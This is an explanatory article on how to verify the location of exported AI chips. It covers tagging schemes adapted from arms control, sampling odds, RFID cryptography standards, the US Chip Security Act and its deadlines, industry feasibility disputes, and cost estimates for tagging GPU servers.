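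Fetter and Garwin proposed making one tag for each missile the treaty allows and attaching it to that missile. Any missile without a tag would then be illegal, so inspectors would not have to count them all.

Inspectors can then rely on samples. If 1% of chips have no tag, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 chips. Population size makes little difference, so 300 checks are enough for a site with 10,000 GPUs or a country with a million. However, 1% of a million GPUs is 10,000, worth $300 million at $30,000 each. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting a 0.1% share.

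This works only if the tags are hard to copy. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) give the example of a country that is allowed 20,000 tanks at 50 sites and secretly adds 10% more. If the tags are painted numbers, the country can paint duplicates on the extra tanks. Inspectors who visit two sites and check a tenth of the tanks then have a 1.4% chance of seeing the same number twice. If nobody can copy the tags, a visit to one site has a 98% chance of exposing the violation. The serial number on a server's label has the same weakness as a painted number because it is also easy to copy.

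Export control differs from this example because diversion leaves a lawful site with too few chips, not too many. An inspector could check 300 GPUs in the racks and find a valid tag on every one while 1,000 others were in China. To detect missing chips, the inspector should pick 300 entries from the registry and ask the owner to produce those chips. If 1% of the registered chips are gone, the sample again has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling from the racks is useful for finding chips brought in from elsewhere.

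Neither sample includes chips at a secret site in Shenzhen. Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags cannot reveal hidden stockpiles and would be useful only alongside other methods. They expected tags to keep hidden weapons out of official repair and test facilities, so a cheating country would have to build secret facilities. Nvidia could likewise refuse to repair GPUs without a registered tag, but the effect would be limited because independent repair shops in Shenzhen were already fixing banned Nvidia GPUs in 2025.

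### When only some chips have tags

Suppose 1% of the GPUs in a region are there illegally and have no tags. If an inspector finds an untagged GPU, the chance that it is there illegally depends on how many of the lawful GPUs have working tags.

| Lawful GPUs with a working tag | Chance that an untagged GPU is illegal |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

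If half the lawful GPUs had tags, the inspector would find about 50 lawful untagged GPUs for every illegal one, so a missing tag would be practically worthless as evidence. Broken tags have the same effect. Even if the makers tagged every GPU and only 1% of the tags failed, half the GPUs without a working tag would be lawful.

The standard could start with a new generation of GPUs and cover every one from its first sale, because an inspector can tell a new model from an H100. An untagged GPU of that generation would then be suspicious even if millions of older GPUs had no tags. Fetter and Garwin warn that tags cannot make up for a vague definition of what is covered, so the standard would have to define the covered models precisely.

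On-chip keys are much closer to full coverage than a radio tag standard, which would start with none. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed for location tracking. Fetter and Garwin foresaw tagging systems with no physical tag, and a secret key in each GPU could serve as such a system. Chip models that have this key are fully covered when they leave the factory.

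### Readers at every site

A licence could require a data centre to install readers before it receives any tagged chips. "Every site" would then mean every licensed site, and no one would have a lawful reason to keep a tagged chip anywhere else.

This would be expensive for small buyers. At the example site with 10,000 GPUs, the readers and their installation cost about $13 per GPU. A company with 32 GPUs would need a $1,500 reader and perhaps a day of an inspector's time for another $1,500, or about $94 per GPU. The verifier could instead send someone with a portable reader occasionally.

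Fetter and Garwin also suggest putting readers at choke points that most of the items have to pass through. For AI chips, these could be the warehouses of the few large distributors, the main freight airports and the official repair centres. Readers there could check shipments to hundreds of small buyers without any equipment in the buyers' buildings. The readers could not track the chips after delivery, but on-chip checks could take over then.

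### One protocol

A common radio protocol does not guarantee that a reader can authenticate a tag. The international standard for RFID security, ISO/IEC 29167, defines several cryptographic methods, called suites. One uses AES, another uses a lighter cipher called PRESENT, and others use public-key cryptography. If a tag and a reader support different suites, both can comply with the standard, but the reader still cannot authenticate the tag.

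A standard for AI chips would therefore have to make one suite compulsory. Otherwise, a site with servers from several makers might need several kinds of reader. A second set of 79 UHF readers would cost the example site about $120,000 more, though needing it would not weaken the evidence.

Server makers appear to have no common scheme for security tags that a universal standard could build on. HP's 2008 plan covered only its own servers and was meant for tracking inventory.

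### Keys and records

If BIS, the chipmaker, a Malaysian agency and a private auditor each had a copy of every tag's AES key, a thief who broke into any one of them could imitate all the tags. It would be safer for one online service to check the tags' answers for everyone, or for the tags to use public-key signatures.

Auditors would have to link their records. Suppose two auditors keep separate registers. An owner could register the same 1,250 servers with one auditor for a site in Johor and with the other for a site in Jakarta, then move them to each site before the auditor's visit. Both auditors would find genuine tags. If they compared their registers, they would notice the duplicates immediately.

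Companies may not want competitors or foreign governments to see their whole inventory. For armies with the same concern, Fetter and Garwin proposed that a neutral party keep the list and answer only yes or no when an inspector asks whether a particular tank is allowed in a particular zone. A chip registry could answer in the same way when an inspector asks whether a particular tag is allowed in a particular building.

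The verifiers would not all have to use tags. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a common format for the result of a location check, whatever method produced it. One country could use tag readers and another pings, and BIS could process both results in the same way.

### Passports, payment cards and phones

Electronic passports, payment cards and mobile phones already rely on the kind of system that a tag standard would need, and billions of people use them. Each of these systems works partly because of conditions that data centres lack.

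Electronic passports follow Doc 9303, a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. The issuing country signs the data on the passport's chip, and border officers in other countries check the signature with a public key. The signature shows nobody has altered the data, but a forger could copy the data and signature to another chip. The standard therefore includes optional anti-cloning checks, which use a private key that never leaves the chip.

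These parts would suit AI chips well. Countries can issue their own keys and still check one another's passports, so a tag standard would not need a single worldwide key authority. But the reader at a border belongs to the government, and an officer can compare the photograph with the traveller's face. An unattended reader in the chip owner's building is not under government control, and no officer is there to make a similar check.

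With payment cards, the shop has the reader, just as the chip owner does in a tag system. But the shop wants to be paid, so it has little reason to accept a false card, while a smuggler wants the reader to accept a false tag. Card companies spread the technology in the United States by making shops without chip terminals liable, from 2015, for much of the fraud committed with copied cards. As more shops installed terminals, fraud moved towards online purchases, where nobody reads the chip. Smugglers would probably move to sites without tag readers in the same way.

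The phone system is the closest parallel to chip smuggling because it deals with stolen goods. Every mobile phone has an identity number, the IMEI, which it sends to the network when it connects. IAPS explains that the network compares this number with a central blocklist and rejects phones reported stolen. But the phone sends no proof that the number is genuine. Thieves have long known how to change the number, and Britain made doing so a crime in 2002. They can also sell stolen phones in countries whose networks do not use the same blocklist.

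All three systems control access to something the user wants: entry to a country, a purchase or a phone connection. A GPU can keep working without anyone's permission. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to change this with a bill next year. It would require licences for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Without such a rule, the verifier can threaten to withhold future chips, repairs or software, but that threat matters much less to a shell company that plans to disappear than to an established cloud company.

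### Who could impose a standard

Standards bodies such as ISO can write a tag standard but cannot make anybody use it. The United States made electronic passports a condition of visa-free travel, and it could similarly make tags a condition of an export licence.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between methods that need access to a suspected country and methods that need an agreement with the main hardware makers. A tag system with readers at each site needs both, because the makers have to attach the tags and the host country has to let somebody install and inspect the readers. Delay-based checks need the makers' cooperation but can often work without site access.

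Nvidia could impose a tag standard by contract, as it does with Fleet Intelligence. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Fleet Intelligence to gain official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. But a contract with cloud companies would not bind a small reseller's customer or cover chips from AMD. A licence condition would cover all American chipmakers.

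### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

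On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the Act had changed little (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren said one aim of the legislation was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". She seems to have meant tracking in general, since the Act does not require radio tags.

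The most detailed text is in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor of the Act, offered to the House defence bill in June. The wording in the final package may differ. His amendment sets the following deadlines for the Department of Commerce:

| Time after the Act becomes law | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
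| 270 days | Propose rules |
| 1 year | Require a mechanism for covered chips that move to or within a foreign country |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess possible improvements |

The amendment is broad enough to allow tags. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. Its examples are on-site audits, statements by reliable companies that all their chips are accounted for, and pings from landmark servers. The department can also accept any other mechanism that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. A company could propose tags under this provision or use them to speed up an audit.

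The amendment does not direct the department to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This would seem to exclude a compulsory tag on the circuit board or in the chip's package. A label on the outside of a server is a borderline case. It changes nothing inside the server, but the covered products include whole computers, so adding a label could count as a physical change. The mechanisms must also be feasible on the day the Act becomes law, and nobody has yet shown that tags work on modern GPU servers.

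The amendment does not aim for universal coverage either. It exempts chips in the United States and lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. The American exemption would weaken a counting rule abroad only slightly, since a new GPU found in Malaysia without a required tag would still be suspicious. Regional differences would weaken it more, because if Malaysia required tags and Indonesia allowed pings, an untagged GPU in Malaysia might have come from Indonesia.

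The amendment goes further on records, allowing the department to keep a list of covered chips, with the location and current user of each, and to require companies to supply the information. This list could become the common registry that tags need, and it would be just as useful for pings and inspections.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Foster, who sponsors the Act with Huizenga, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Infobae, which repeats his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed what Foster says. In September, Nvidia and AMD were still seeking changes to the Act, according to a Politico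 report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

In support of location checks, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on the H100. Trade associations want the technology proven on a global scale before the law takes effect, but the CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can provide this proof until companies deploy it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad has further weakened the claim that location checks are infeasible.

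All of this evidence concerns software and pings, so it is still fair to call tags untested. Before requiring tags, the Department of Commerce would need at least a trial on working GPU servers that measured missed readings, broken tags and the time needed to investigate both.

Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that honest companies would bear most of the burden, including the work of dealing with false alarms, while smugglers found ways around the system. This objection applies more to tags than to pings. If 1% of server tags failed each year, 100 sites like the example would have to explain about 1,250 failures a year. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives expect compulsory tracking to discourage exports, and that trade groups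 say Chinese competitors would gain. A buyer might well object more to foreign inspectors and tag readers in its building than to a software update.

### Suspicion of backdoors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to add tracking. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and later gave a similar assurance about Fleet Intelligence.

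The CAIS Action Fund replies that the chip's owner would control the ping software, which could not read a customer's data or stop the chip. Huizenga's amendment also rules out any duty to require a kill switch. These are reasonable answers, but a foreign buyer cannot take a GPU apart to confirm that it has no hidden functions.

A separate tag is easier to inspect than a component built into the chip. Fetter and Garwin suggest supplying twice as many tags as needed and letting the inspected country choose half at random to dismantle. At $5 per tag, this would cost the example site an extra $6,250. A passive tag on the server's case also has no connection to the GPU, so it can't read the GPU's data or interfere with its calculations. This isolation is an advantage over on-chip components, but a smaller one if the tag and the GPU have to communicate to prove that they belong together.

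The choice of cipher could also cause suspicion. ISO/IEC 29167 includes suites based on SIMON and SPECK, which the US National Security Agency designed. Delegates from several countries opposed the same ciphers in another ISO standard because they did not trust the agency. A tag standard for export would have a better chance of being accepted if it used AES, which cryptographers around the world have studied for decades.

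### False answers in a common format

Suppose all sites and verifiers adopt one protocol, but nobody attests the readers. A smuggler in Johor removes the tags from 1,250 servers, puts them in a storage room and sells the servers. A cheap computer queries the tags every hour and reports that each one is in its proper rack. The reports have the right format and contain genuine answers from the tags, so every verifier accepts them.

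A common standard makes cheating easier because a smuggler who writes a program to fake a pass at one site can use it at others or sell it to other smugglers, rather than having to write five programs for five incompatible systems. If countries accept one another's results, a false pass from the least careful verifier is accepted in all of them.

Universal coverage lets the verifier treat a missing reading as a warning, while attestation gives the verifier a reason to believe a normal reading. This supports IAPS's decision to require both. However, even an attested reader needs a seal or other evidence of where it is and what its antenna is reading.

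### The contents of a workable standard

Fetter and Garwin list nine requirements for arms control tags. Most apply to AI chips with little change: nobody should be able to copy a tag, fool its reader or move it unnoticed, and it should be reliable and reveal no more than verification needs. The requirement that a tag not reveal a missile's current location, which an enemy could use to aim an attack, does not apply, because the verifier wants to know where AI chips are.

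They also accept a cost of up to a few percent of the weapon's price. For a $30,000 GPU, 2% would be $600, far more than any tag system considered here. The standard would have to specify at least the following:

| Part of the standard | What it would specify |
|---|---|
| Scope | The exact models, and the date from which every new one needs a tag |
| Radio and cryptography | One compulsory suite and the longest permitted response time |
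| Attachment | The tag's position, and how often it must break when somebody removes it |
| Readers | Attested reports, and seals that an independent inspector attaches |
| Registry | One linked record for each tag and its chips, updated after repair, resale or scrapping |
| Missing readings | How soon the owner must explain them, and the penalty for failing to do so |
| Inspections | Who may enter, how much notice they give, and what happens if the owner refuses |

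The standard should treat a refused inspection as a failed check, even if no one has found an untagged chip. Fetter and Garwin doubt that inspectors would ever find an untagged missile, because a country with something to hide would delay or refuse the visit. They also fear that other countries would come to accept only a missing tag as evidence of a violation.

### Conditions for each class of adversary

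An established cloud company that fears penalties is **minimally adversarial**. For such owners, cryptographic tags on the servers, a common registry and unannounced visits with a portable reader would probably be enough, without fixed readers at every site. But the same companies would also install software for on-chip checks, which could run every day.

The verifier would need everything in the table above if the owner were **covertly adversarial**. It would also have to confirm that each tag was attached to the right GPU, most easily with the GPU's own key, and set a deadline for new chips to report after shipment. If that key is secure and landmark servers are close enough, tags would be worth adding only where delay measurement works poorly, such as for crated chips and sites near borders.

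No tag standard would work against an openly adversarial government, which could seize the chips. At most, the verifier would get a warning in time to stop the next shipment.

### The cost of tagging chips already in use

Huizenga's amendment applies when a chip moves to or within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips already abroad that stay where they are. A separate programme could tag those chips, and the cheapest method is to put tags on the outside of the servers. At ten minutes per server, an inspector would need about 208 hours, or 26 working days, for the example site. Labour would cost $39,000 at $1,500 a day and the tags would cost $6,250, which together come to about $4.50 per GPU. Fixed readers and their installation would bring the total to about $18 per GPU.

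A tag beside each GPU would cost more, and nobody can put one inside a finished package without damaging the package. The 10,000 tags would cost $50,000, and if an inspector needed an hour per server to remove and refit the heat sinks, labour would add about $234,000. If the work damaged one GPU in 200, the site would also lose 50 of them, worth $1.5 million. Few owners would agree to this unless somebody else paid for the damage.

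For a million GPUs at 100 such sites, external tags without fixed readers would cost about $4.5 million. The higher estimate for landmark servers is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, according to Transformer. The servers could check GPUs every day once owners had installed the necessary software or firmware, while inspectors would have to return to each site to get new information from the tags.

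Tagging existing chips also requires a reliable first inventory. An owner who has already diverted 500 of 10,000 GPUs could present the remaining 9,500 and say that the others had broken, or try to obtain genuine tags for 500 dummies. Fetter and Garwin thought that inspectors might let the inspected country attach the tags itself, provided that nobody could move them afterwards, but a suspected smuggler should not be allowed to do so. The inspector would have to compare the GPUs with the maker's sales records and make each one sign a challenge before its server received a tag.
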